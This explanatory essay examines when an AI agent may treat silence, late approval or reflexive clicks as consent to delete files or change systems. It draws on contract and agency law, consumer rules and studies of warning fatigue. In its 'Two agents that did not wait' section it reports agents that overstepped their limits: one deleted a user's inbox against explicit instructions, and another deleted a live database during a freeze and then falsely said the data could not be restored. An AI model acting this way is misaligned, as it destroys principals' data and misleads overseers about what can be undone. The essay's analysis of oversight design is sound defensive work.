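*Vogt v. Madden* (Idaho Court of Appeals, 1985) shows how narrow these exceptions are. Harold Vogt had farmed Bob Madden's land in 1979 and 1980 for a share of the crop. He told Madden that he planned to grow pinto beans in 1981. By Vogt's own account, Madden never said yes, but Vogt came away thinking they had a deal. Madden leased the land to someone else, and a jury awarded Vogt $18,540, of which $16,540 was for the lost 1981 crop.

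The appeals court reversed the award for 1981. Vogt had not farmed the land that year, so Madden had taken no benefit from him. Nothing suggested that Madden meant his silence as a yes. The two men had expressly agreed on each earlier season, which counted against Vogt. By the same reasoning, an owner who has always answered an AI agent's requests with "yes" or "no" has given the agent no reason to treat silence as approval.

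Previous dealings can also make a seller's silence count as acceptance. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, a wholesaler's travelling salesman took an order for meal from a shopkeeper. The wholesaler could have rejected the order through the salesman each week, or written or telegraphed on any day, but it did nothing until the shopkeeper asked for delivery. The court treated its silence as acceptance. The wholesaler had sought the order, so it was fair to expect an answer.

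The second exception comes closest to the agent's message, but it requires both an announcement that silence will count as approval and an owner who intends the silence as a yes. Both requirements are met if the owner reads the message at 3:02, wants the folder gone and deliberately lets the deadline pass. If the owner stayed silent only because they were with a client, the log would be identical but the second requirement would not be met.

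Contract law decides whether two parties have made a bargain, so these cases don't settle whether an agent may delete its principal's files. The rule still carries over, because it would be unfair if one person could oblige another to answer a letter merely by writing it. A principal can take on that obligation, for instance by telling the agent, "Send me the day's clean-up list at noon and go ahead at five if I haven't objected." The permission then comes from that instruction, and the later silence only means that the principal has not withdrawn it.

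### Subscriptions that continue until the customer objects

US consumer law allows sellers to treat silence as acceptance if the customer has first agreed to that arrangement. The oldest federal rule on the subject, the FTC's *16 CFR Part 425*, dates from 1973 and covers "prenotification" plans such as book clubs. Under these plans, a seller automatically ships goods to subscribers and bills them unless they expressly reject the goods in time.

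The seller must disclose seven terms before anyone subscribes, including how to reject a selection, any minimum purchase and the right to cancel. Before each shipment, the seller must announce the selection and enclose a form for refusing it. The FTC's *Section 425.1* requires the seller to give subscribers at least ten days to mail the form. If the announcement arrives too late to allow ten days, the subscriber can return the goods for full credit, and the seller pays the postage.

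A book club can treat silence as acceptance because the subscriber joined knowingly, has ten days to object and can return the book if the notice came late. The firm's owner agreed to no such arrangement, had ten minutes to object and cannot get the files back.

The main federal law for online sales is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, the statute behind the Amazon Prime case. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) lists its three requirements as clear disclosure, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. Under these requirements, a seller can treat a customer's silence as agreement to continue a subscription but not to start one.

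The FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024), often called the "click to cancel" rule, would have replaced the 1973 rule with a much broader one covering all negative option programs in any medium. It would have required separate consent to the negative option and made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, before its main provisions took effect. According to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026), the court found that the FTC had not done a legally required preliminary regulatory analysis. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the challengers, says the FTC needed the analysis because the rule's economic impact exceeded a statutory threshold. The decision concerned procedure, so it does not suggest that the rule's standards for consent were wrong.

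The FTC has since put the 1973 text back in force through its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule*. In March 2026 it restarted rulemaking with a request for public comment, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). The FTC included no draft rule and asked whether a new one was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Comments closed on 13 April. As of 2 October, the FTC had not announced a replacement, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026).

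New York City's own rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, covers subscriptions that renew automatically and free trials that turn into paid plans. Before asking for payment details or consent, a business must explain the price, how often it will charge, the renewal terms, the cancellation deadline and how to cancel. Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Civil penalties are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, and businesses may also have to repay customers.

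Negative options can lower transaction costs and keep a service uninterrupted, as Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in a statement quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026). Few people would want their internet connection to stop every month until they confirmed that they still needed it. An agent that renews the firm's storage plan on the same terms offers a similar convenience. But deleting a folder is a new act, and waiting for approval would not interrupt anything the owner already relies on.

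### Goods that nobody ordered

Some sellers mailed people goods they had not requested and then demanded payment. *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, another part of Williston's treatise, records an older view that someone who silently accepted such goods, knowing that the sender expected payment, had in effect agreed to buy them.

Federal law reversed this in 1970. A person who receives unordered merchandise in the mail may treat it as a gift and keep it, use it or throw it away without owing anything. LegalMatch's *Silence as Acceptance in Contracts* explains that recipients don't have to do anything, and that inaction generally does not commit them to buy.

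The gift rule goes further than *Felthouse*, where the uncle failed to get the horse but lost nothing by trying. A company that mails unordered goods also loses the goods, so it has a reason not to send them. The statute does not apply to software, but providers could adopt the same principle for work they bill by usage. If an agent announces a $200 computing job, hears nothing and runs it, the provider should bear the cost, because otherwise it can earn money whenever a customer overlooks a message.

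### Where silence works

Many open-source software projects make routine decisions by "lazy consensus". In the Apache Software Foundation's version, a contributor posts a plan to the project's mailing list and goes ahead if nobody objects within a stated period, commonly three days. This saves dozens of people from replying just to say they agree, and it lets volunteers make progress while others are away.

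It meets Simmons's conditions fairly well. Contributors know the convention when they join, and the message states the deadline. Three days is usually enough time for people in different time zones who have other jobs. Objecting takes one email, although a contributor who wants to block a code change has to give a technical reason. If an objection comes too late, the project can use version control to restore the earlier code.

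A project also has many people watching. If each person who opposes a bad change has a 70% chance of staying silent, a change with one opponent goes through 70% of the time. With five opponents who respond independently, the chance that all stay silent is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and with ten it is about 3%. The real protection is weaker because people do not respond independently, since each may assume that someone else is checking. The firm's agent messages only one owner, so if the owner stays silent, no colleague will object instead.

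Apache uses lazy consensus for some decisions, but it requires at least three votes in favour to publish an official release, because the project cannot recall software that thousands of people have downloaded.

Boards of directors use a similar method, the consent agenda, to deal with several items at once. The American Hospital Association's *Policy on Consent Agendas* limits it to routine matters that should need no discussion, and calls for members to receive the supporting material at least a week before the meeting. Members can usually move any item to the ordinary agenda without giving a reason. The board then generally votes on the remaining items together, so it does not rely on silence alone.

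A short deadline can also be useful when the agent already has permission. Suppose the owner has told the agent to delete backups more than a year old. A ten-minute warning before each deletion gives the owner an extra chance to catch a mistake. At the response rates above, the owner would stop 6 of every 20 unwanted deletions, which is poor oversight but better than no warning. Without the earlier permission, an unanswered warning would be the agent's only basis for deleting a backup, and that is not enough.

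### What an agent may do without an answer

An agent without prior permission should act on silence only if the action is reversible and there is evidence that the person saw the request. The action must be reversible because someone who has seen the request may still misread it or run out of time to respond. The evidence is necessary because someone who doesn't know about a change won't think to undo it, even if doing so takes one click.

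The objection period should start when the owner opens the request, because delivery to the owner's phone is not evidence that the owner saw it. Opening the request is better evidence, though people sometimes open messages without reading them. If the owner never opens it, the period never starts, and the agent continues with other work.

An action is reversible, for this purpose, if the owner can undo it without help or serious loss and has enough time to discover the problem first. Moving old-backups to a recycle bin that empties itself after 30 days does not qualify, because the owner may not look for the ledgers until the spring audit, after they have been deleted. Automatic deletion would again count the owner's silence as approval, so emptying the bin should require an actual answer. Sending an email or sharing a password is never reversible in this sense.

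The log should also record silence separately from approval. "Opened Wednesday 3:25 p.m.; no objection by Thursday 3:25 p.m." is accurate, whereas "approved by user" would record a decision that the owner may never have made. EU data protection law likewise does not treat silence as consent.

For the owner who came out of the meeting at 3:25, the message could have read:

> The agent will move the folder old-backups, which contains 38 ledger files from last year, to cheaper storage 24 hours after you open this message, unless you press "Leave it where it is". You can move it back later at no charge. The agent will not delete the folder unless you approve a separate request.

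## Approval sought after the agent has acted

A request that waits for an explicit answer can still come too late. Suppose the firm has forty nightly backups, each containing only the changes since the night before. The agent deletes the oldest twenty and then asks, "OK to delete the old backups?" The other twenty can't restore anything without the deleted ones, so the owner says yes. The log now shows the owner approving the deletion of all forty, although the owner only decided about the twenty that the agent had already made useless.

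The agent has presented the owner with a fait accompli by acting before the owner decided. Refusing now would mean undoing the action, which the owner can't do in this case.

### What a late "yes" reveals

Suppose the agent could cut the storage bill in two ways. Plan A moves the firm's archive to a new storage company, and plan B compresses the files where they are. Counting savings, reliability and staff time, plan A is worth $2,000 to the firm and plan B $5,000. If the agent asks first, the owner compares these figures and refuses plan A.

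If the agent has already moved the archive under plan A, switching to plan B costs $4,000 in transfer fees and staff time. Keeping plan A is now worth $2,000 to the firm, and switching is worth $5,000 − $4,000 = $1,000, so the owner is right to accept plan A. But the firm is $3,000 worse off than if the agent had asked first.

Writing *A* and *B* for the values of the two plans and *C* for the cost of undoing, the owner's two decisions are:

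- before the act, accept plan A if *A* > *B*
- after the act, accept plan A if *A* > *B* − *C*

A late "yes" therefore shows only that plan B was not better by more than *C*. If the owner loses nothing by undoing the action, a late answer is as informative as an early one. If the action can't be undone, as with a permanent deletion, every owner has to accept it whatever they wanted, so the answer is uninformative.

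The table gives an example with many owners, whose preferences range evenly from plan A being $5,000 better to plan B being $5,000 better.

| Cost of undoing | Owners who accept plan A afterwards | Share of those owners who would have refused beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 17% |
| $4,000 | 90% | 44% |
| $5,000 or more | 100% | 50% |

The 90% acceptance rate is high mainly because refusing is expensive, but a developer who saw only the rate might take it as evidence that the agent chooses well. A late refusal is much stronger evidence of the owner's preference than a late acceptance, because an owner who pays $4,000 to go back must value plan B at least $4,000 more than plan A.

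The owner also has to know how much it would cost to undo the agent's action, and the agent often provides that estimate. If undoing it would cost $500 but the agent reports $4,000, the owner keeps a plan worth $2,000 and gives up one that would have been worth $4,500 even after the $500 was paid.

### Sunk costs and earlier commitments

The calculation above assumes that the owner counts only future costs, but people often count past ones too. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a radar-evading plane. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. In another group, who were told of no earlier investment, only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed to spend $1 million on the same plane.

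An owner might similarly keep the new storage service because the agent has already spent two days on the move. Those two days are gone whatever the owner decides, whereas the owner would pay the $4,000 only if they went back. The move also makes the new service the status quo, which gives it the advantages of a default.

Having agreed earlier can add to the pressure to approve. In *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance* (1978), Robert Cialdini, John Cacioppo and colleagues asked students to take part in an experiment that started at 7 a.m. Among students told the time at the outset, 31% agreed and 24% turned up. Among those asked to agree before they heard the time, 56% still agreed after hearing it and 53% turned up.

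In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the related "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which a small request precedes a large one. They asked Californian women to let a team of men spend two hours cataloguing the products in their homes. Only 22% of those who received just this request agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. In a second experiment, 17% of householders with no earlier request agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawn, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign with a similar message. Later reviews found much smaller average effects, so these results probably overstate the technique's usual strength.

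Both techniques depend on the person having already agreed to something, so neither matches an agent that acts without any approval. They are closer to an agent that gets approval to move the archive and mentions a $400 transfer fee halfway through. The sunk-cost result applies more directly to late requests. All these effects make people more likely to accept, so the table probably understates how many late approvals come from people who would have refused.

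### The fait accompli in international conflict

Governments use faits accomplis deliberately. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges the situation in its favour and leaves the other to stop or turn aside. He also described how small steps can gradually weaken a rule. In his example, a child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth a confrontation.

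The political scientist Dan Altman compared this strategy with open threats in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017). He defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that one side takes unilaterally, expecting its opponent to give way rather than escalate. Between 1918 and 2016, he counted 112 seizures of territory but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state cede territory. States therefore gained land more often by seizing it than by threatening, but the figures don't measure how often each method succeeded when tried. The side that acts first can also misjudge its opponent. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain sent a fleet and took them back.

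When an agent acts before asking, it changes the options of the firm's owner, even if nobody planned it. Unlike a state facing a rival's fait accompli, the owner can shut the agent down without starting a war. Training that rewards approvals could also encourage agents to ask late, since more users accept once refusing has become harder. Developers should therefore exclude late acceptances from any measure of approval they use in training.

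### Ratification in agency law

The law of human agents allows a principal to accept an unauthorised act afterwards. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* calls this ratification. Ratifying an act generally gives it the same legal effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. If an employee signs a storage contract without permission, and the owner learns of it but keeps using the service and paying the bills, the owner has probably ratified the contract.

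The Restatement sets several limits:

- *Knowledge.* Ratification does not bind a principal who lacked knowledge of the material facts and was unaware of the gap. Someone who knows that facts are missing and accepts anyway takes the risk.
- *No partial ratification.* The principal must accept or reject a single transaction as a whole. The owner cannot keep the contract's low price and reject its three-year term.
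- *Timing.* Ratification comes too late if the other party has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding that party to the deal would be unfair.
- *Misrepresentation.* Someone who obtains ratification by misrepresenting the facts cannot benefit from it.
- *Avoiding a loss.* A principal who ratifies to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible.

The last limit fits the archive example. If an owner keeps an employee's unauthorised contract because leaving it would cost $4,000, the owner is bound to the storage company, but the employee can't use that acceptance as a defence. The law treats the owner's decision to keep the contract as separate from whether the employee had permission to sign it.

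These rules do not apply directly to an AI agent, because the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court might treat an order placed by a firm's software as the firm's own, which would leave nothing to ratify. Most of the limits are still good standards for requests made after the agent has acted. The ban on partial ratification is less suitable because it protects the other party to a contract, and there is no such party when an agent rearranges the firm's own files. If the agent compressed some folders and moved others, the firm should be able to keep the compression and reverse the move.

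### Environmental studies that follow the decision

US environmental law is stricter about late review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a proposal before committing to it. *Metcalf v. Daley*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2000, concerned the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State that wanted to resume hunting gray whales. In March 1996, the government's oceans agency signed an agreement to support the tribe's request for a quota. The agency completed its environmental assessment in October 1997 and found no significant impact.

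The court held that the assessment came too late. The hunt still needed an international quota when the agency signed its agreement with the tribe, but the court considered the agency committed once it signed. It thought the agreement had probably slanted the later assessment, and it said that a review must not serve as "a subterfuge designed to rationalize a decision already made". It ordered the government to suspend the agreement and prepare a new assessment.

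In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about the scope and detail of environmental studies, but that case was not about studies done after an agency has already committed to a plan.

Ratification determines whether a principal takes on the legal consequences of an act, which a person can reasonably decide afterwards. Environmental review, by contrast, is meant to improve the decision, so it works only while the agency can still choose something else. The firm's owner can likewise accept the consequences of a finished move, but that acceptance is not evidence that anyone oversaw the decision to make it.

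### Two agents that did not wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

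Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The safeguards she had relied on in the test were only instructions in the agent's prompt, and the real inbox was too large for them. Ahmed also mentions "compaction", the condensing of long sessions, which removed users' instructions in some of the file-damage reports. TechBriefly says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while a speaker quoted by Ahmed said it deleted the entire inbox.

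After the deletion, the agent apologized and promised it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise added no protection, because nothing in the software prevented another deletion. Yan (2026) concludes more broadly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction to confirm first may not be enforced, and that a person may intervene too late once the agent has started.

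In the second case, in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his test and that the agent confirmed it when he asked.

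The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. He tried anyway and recovered it with modest effort. Had he believed the agent, he would have accepted a loss that he could reverse. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases gives the strongest protection of the three because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

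Both agents had clear instructions to wait, acted anyway and then described what they had done, but did not ask for approval afterwards. The Replit case is another reason to use a record that the agent cannot edit to check whether an action can be undone. Yue's case shows why a stop command has to work from wherever the person is.

### Reviewing finished work

Being able to undo an agent's work easily protects people only if they notice that something needs undoing. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people review a coding agent's finished work. Its 36 participants each used the agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that failed an automatic check in two, and had a defect that passed the check in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question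 the agent before handing the work in.

Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence after the task at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the work is sound.

Few of the misses came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check. In 40 they examined a risk connected to the task's requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised the defect. One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

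Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the silent defects than beginners did (57% compared with 17%), though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

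The study shows that people can miss most hidden errors even when fixing them is easy. Participants only had to edit a short function, so the difficulty of undoing the agent's work cannot explain the misses. The 39% figure is not a general detection rate, because the researchers planted the defects and success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The study also can't show whether reviewing the agent's plan before it wrote the code would have caught more errors, because no group did this.

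### Checkpoints during a task

If an agent asks for approval during a task, the user can catch an error before later steps build on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip and processing invoices. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. Participants typically looked at the final result, searched the history for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the remaining steps.

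In two hotel-booking trials, participants did not identify the agent's error. In that task, the agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, which was not clearly wrong. A person who would have picked a cheaper hotel can easily accept such a booking once the agent has made it.

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chooses when to ask. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is:

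T(*i*, *j*) = time to check + P(no error) × T\*(*j*) + Σₘ P(first error at *m*) × [time to find, correct and redo + T\*(*m* − 1)]

Here T\* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, and the sum covers every step *m* between the two checks. The program works backwards from the last step, choosing the next checkpoint that gives the lowest total. More frequent checks add interruptions but leave fewer steps to search and redo.

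In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Checkpoints reduced completion time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints interrupted their work.

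The simulated agents made many mistakes. In the image-editing task, each of the 12 steps had a 91% chance of success, so the chance of finishing without an error was only 32% (0.91¹²). At 99% per step, it would be 89%, and checkpoints would save much less time. A scheduler that minimises time would therefore schedule fewer checkpoints as agents improve.

However, the model measures only time, so it treats deleting the ledgers as no worse than a typing error that takes as long to correct. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears, but these checkpoints have to come before the action.

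### What developers tell their models about pausing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that requiring confirmation for every step would often be impractical. It calls for a scope of autonomy that the user and the model both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval. The model must ask before going beyond that scope, even if the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. Each scope must have a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope.

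Within the scope, the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it may need to back up the current state or do a trial run. In one of OpenAI's examples, which closely resembles Yue's case, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the preferred response, the model offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Starting to delete emails without showing the user which ones will be deleted counts as a violation, even though the user asked for deletion.

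*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, relies more on judgement than on fixed procedures. It tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also asks Claude to comply if Anthropic genuinely wants it to pause or stop, and to express any disagreement openly instead of resisting. The stated reason is that stopping is rarely harmful and the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. This passage concerns Anthropic's power to stop the model, not an ordinary user's.

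The constitution also advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandoning it midway, and compares this to a surgeon who should decline an operation rather than stop halfway. An unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. For example, deleting half of the firm's forty backups made the rest useless.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. The guidance can make agents more likely to ask before they act, but software has to make them wait for approval before any action that the person could not easily undo.

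### When acting first is efficient

Developers can reasonably reply that asking first wastes time when work is reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* lists reviewing work afterwards as one of the ways practitioners already oversee agents, along with setting limits in advance and watching the work as it happens. A developer may prefer to see a finished change to a program because a working version is easier to judge than a plan. A developer who doesn't like the change can discard it with one command.

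The undoing-cost model supports this reply, within limits. Let *p* be the chance that the owner would reject an action if they understood it, and *d* the chance that they spot the problem when they review it. If they spot it afterwards, they can pay *U* to undo it or accept the harm *H* of leaving it, and they will choose whichever costs less. Waiting for an answer before acting is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than:

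*p* × *d* × min(*U*, *H*)

Suppose *p* is 5% and *d* is 40%, close to the detection rate in the coding study. If undoing costs $1, asking first is worth only 2 cents, and the agent should go ahead without asking. For the archive, where undoing costs $4,000 and leaving the mistake costs $3,000, asking first is worth $60, which is usually more than a short delay will cost.

This calculation assumes that people review equally well before and after the act. The case for asking first is stronger if they review finished work less carefully, and weaker if a finished version helps them see problems. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that nobody notices, which do the same harm either way.

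An action that is reversible at first may not stay reversible. A change to a program is easy to discard on the first day, but harder to discard after the agent has spent a week building other features on it. Discarding the code also doesn't recall an email that the program sent while the agent was testing it. The agent's software should therefore reassess how hard the work would be to undo as it continues, including effects outside the files the software can restore.

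### The last cheap point of refusal

An agent should ask before the last point at which the person can still refuse cheaply. For the archive, the cost of refusing rises in steps:

| What the agent has done | Cost of going back |
|---|---|
| Compared prices | $0 |
| Copied the archive to the new service and left the original in place | $20 |
| Switched all staff to the new service | $300 |
| Cancelled the old contract and erased the original | $4,000 |

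If the owner regards anything up to $50 as cheap, the agent should ask after copying the archive and before switching the staff. Asking earlier would make refusal slightly cheaper, but the owner would know less, because the agent can report how long the new service takes to retrieve a file only once the copy is in place. Undoing the copy would cost $20, which limits how far that cost can distort the answer. An owner who counts only future costs will accept the new service only if it is better than the alternative or at most $20 worse.

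A request for approval is not late if the owner can still refuse with little loss or rework. An agent may therefore edit a separate copy of a program without asking, because the owner can usually still refuse easily until just before the change goes into the live version. For a permanent deletion, the agent has to ask before it deletes the first file. Software should block the next step until the owner answers, since an agent that only announces the checkpoint may continue without waiting.

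Once that point has passed, any message about the act is a report, and the software should label it as one. Suppose the agent switches the staff without asking. Its message should read:

> At 2:10 p.m. the agent switched all staff to the new storage service without your permission. The old contract is still active and the original archive is intact. Switching back would take about half a day of staff time, or $300. The agent has stopped work on the move. You can switch back or keep the new service, but keeping it will not be recorded as prior approval.

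If the owner keeps a change that the agent made without permission, the log should record it as "kept after an unauthorised change", with the time and what undoing it would require. "Approved" would suggest that the owner had a free choice beforehand. If the agent acted under a standing permission, for instance to block an attack on the firm's network, it should cite that permission in its report instead of asking for a new one.

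The company responsible for the mistake could also pay to reverse it. If the agent's provider covers the $300, the owner can refuse without losing money, so the answer again reflects which service the owner prefers. But payment cannot restore the owner's choice about a ledger that has no other copy.

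## Too many requests for one person to judge

By late afternoon, the firm's owner has approved forty of the agent's requests to open a folder, compress a log or rename a report. In its forty-first request, the agent asks to permanently delete old-backups. It asks before deleting anything, mentions the 38 ledger files and offers three equal buttons. The owner presses "Delete the folder" within a second because the other forty requests were harmless.

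This request meets every standard discussed so far, but the owner didn't read it. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer more requests. The owner may be tired or in a hurry, may have concluded that the agent's requests are always safe, or may have stopped noticing what they contain.

### How people stop noticing warnings

People habituate when they respond less to something they encounter repeatedly without consequence, such as a ticking clock. This can happen to someone who is rested and conscientious. In brain-imaging experiments, activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same security warning and kept falling after that.

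A three-week field experiment showed that repeated warnings also change what people do. Researchers asked 102 students to install and rank apps on their own phones each weekday. The students had to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and they passed a quiz on this rule before starting. At first they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing appearance rejected 76%. Rejections fell even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The students became more careful again after a break of a day or more.

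*Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, provides evidence on a much larger scale, from more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users in mid-2013. Some warned that a site might install harmful software (malware) or trick people into giving away passwords (phishing). Others warned that the browser could not verify a site's identity from its certificate. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite each type of warning.

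| Warning | Chrome users who continued | Firefox users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Phishing | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Certificate problem | 70.2% | 33.0% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, which contradicts the common belief that users ignore them all. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, and users ignored its most frequent type most often. Warnings about an untrusted issuer made up 56% of the total, and users continued past 81.8% of them. Warnings about an expired certificate made up 17.6%, and users continued past 57.4%. Users also dismissed untrusted-issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt consider this pattern consistent with warning fatigue, but they did not vary the frequency. Users may instead find an expired certificate more surprising, because it often appears on a site that used to work.

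The warnings also differed in how often they were right. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas many certificate problems come from a site's configuration mistakes. Users may therefore have learned which warnings deserved attention. Approval requests from AI agents resemble the certificate warnings, since they usually concern something harmless.

People also have little reason to read requests they can't understand, however rarely those requests appear. In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions each time someone installed one, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular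 permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that the permission lists existed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

People can also bring habits from other software to an agent's first request. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent, unimportant notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked. The paper attributes it to habituation rather than fatigue, so a rest would not necessarily remove it. *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, found that people accepted a consent dialog more blindly the more it resembled a software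 licence agreement. People may also pay less attention to an agent's deletion request if it looks like a cookie banner or one of the agent's own progress messages.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, each of which concerns a single action. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic infers from the 97% that many users approve prompts by reflex.

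The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. A perfect reviewer approves 98% of requests if 98% of them are harmless, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests refused by mistake. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *d*)

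If 1% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who goes from catching all of them to catching none raises the approval rate by only one percentage point. A careful reviewer and a careless one can also have the same approval rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One reviewer refuses exactly those 30, while another reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the second stops only about one of the harmful actions on average.

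The rejected plans show that users do push back on some requests. But users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, and the rejected plan may be safe. A plan is also easier to read than a shell command because it is written in ordinary language, and rejecting it wastes less work because the agent has done little so far. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 39% and 3%, as could the fact that one plan replaces many prompts. Plans seem to be a good place for users to express preferences, but these figures are not evidence that users catch more dangerous actions in them.

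*Let the Agent Do It?* provides independent evidence of reflexive approval. Of the practitioners surveyed, 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both figures are probably too low, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another, facing a three-hour deadline, said they read nothing.

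However, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Approving routine requests quickly and reading the dangerous ones is a sensible way to save time if people can spot the dangerous ones at that speed.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested this by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

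The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

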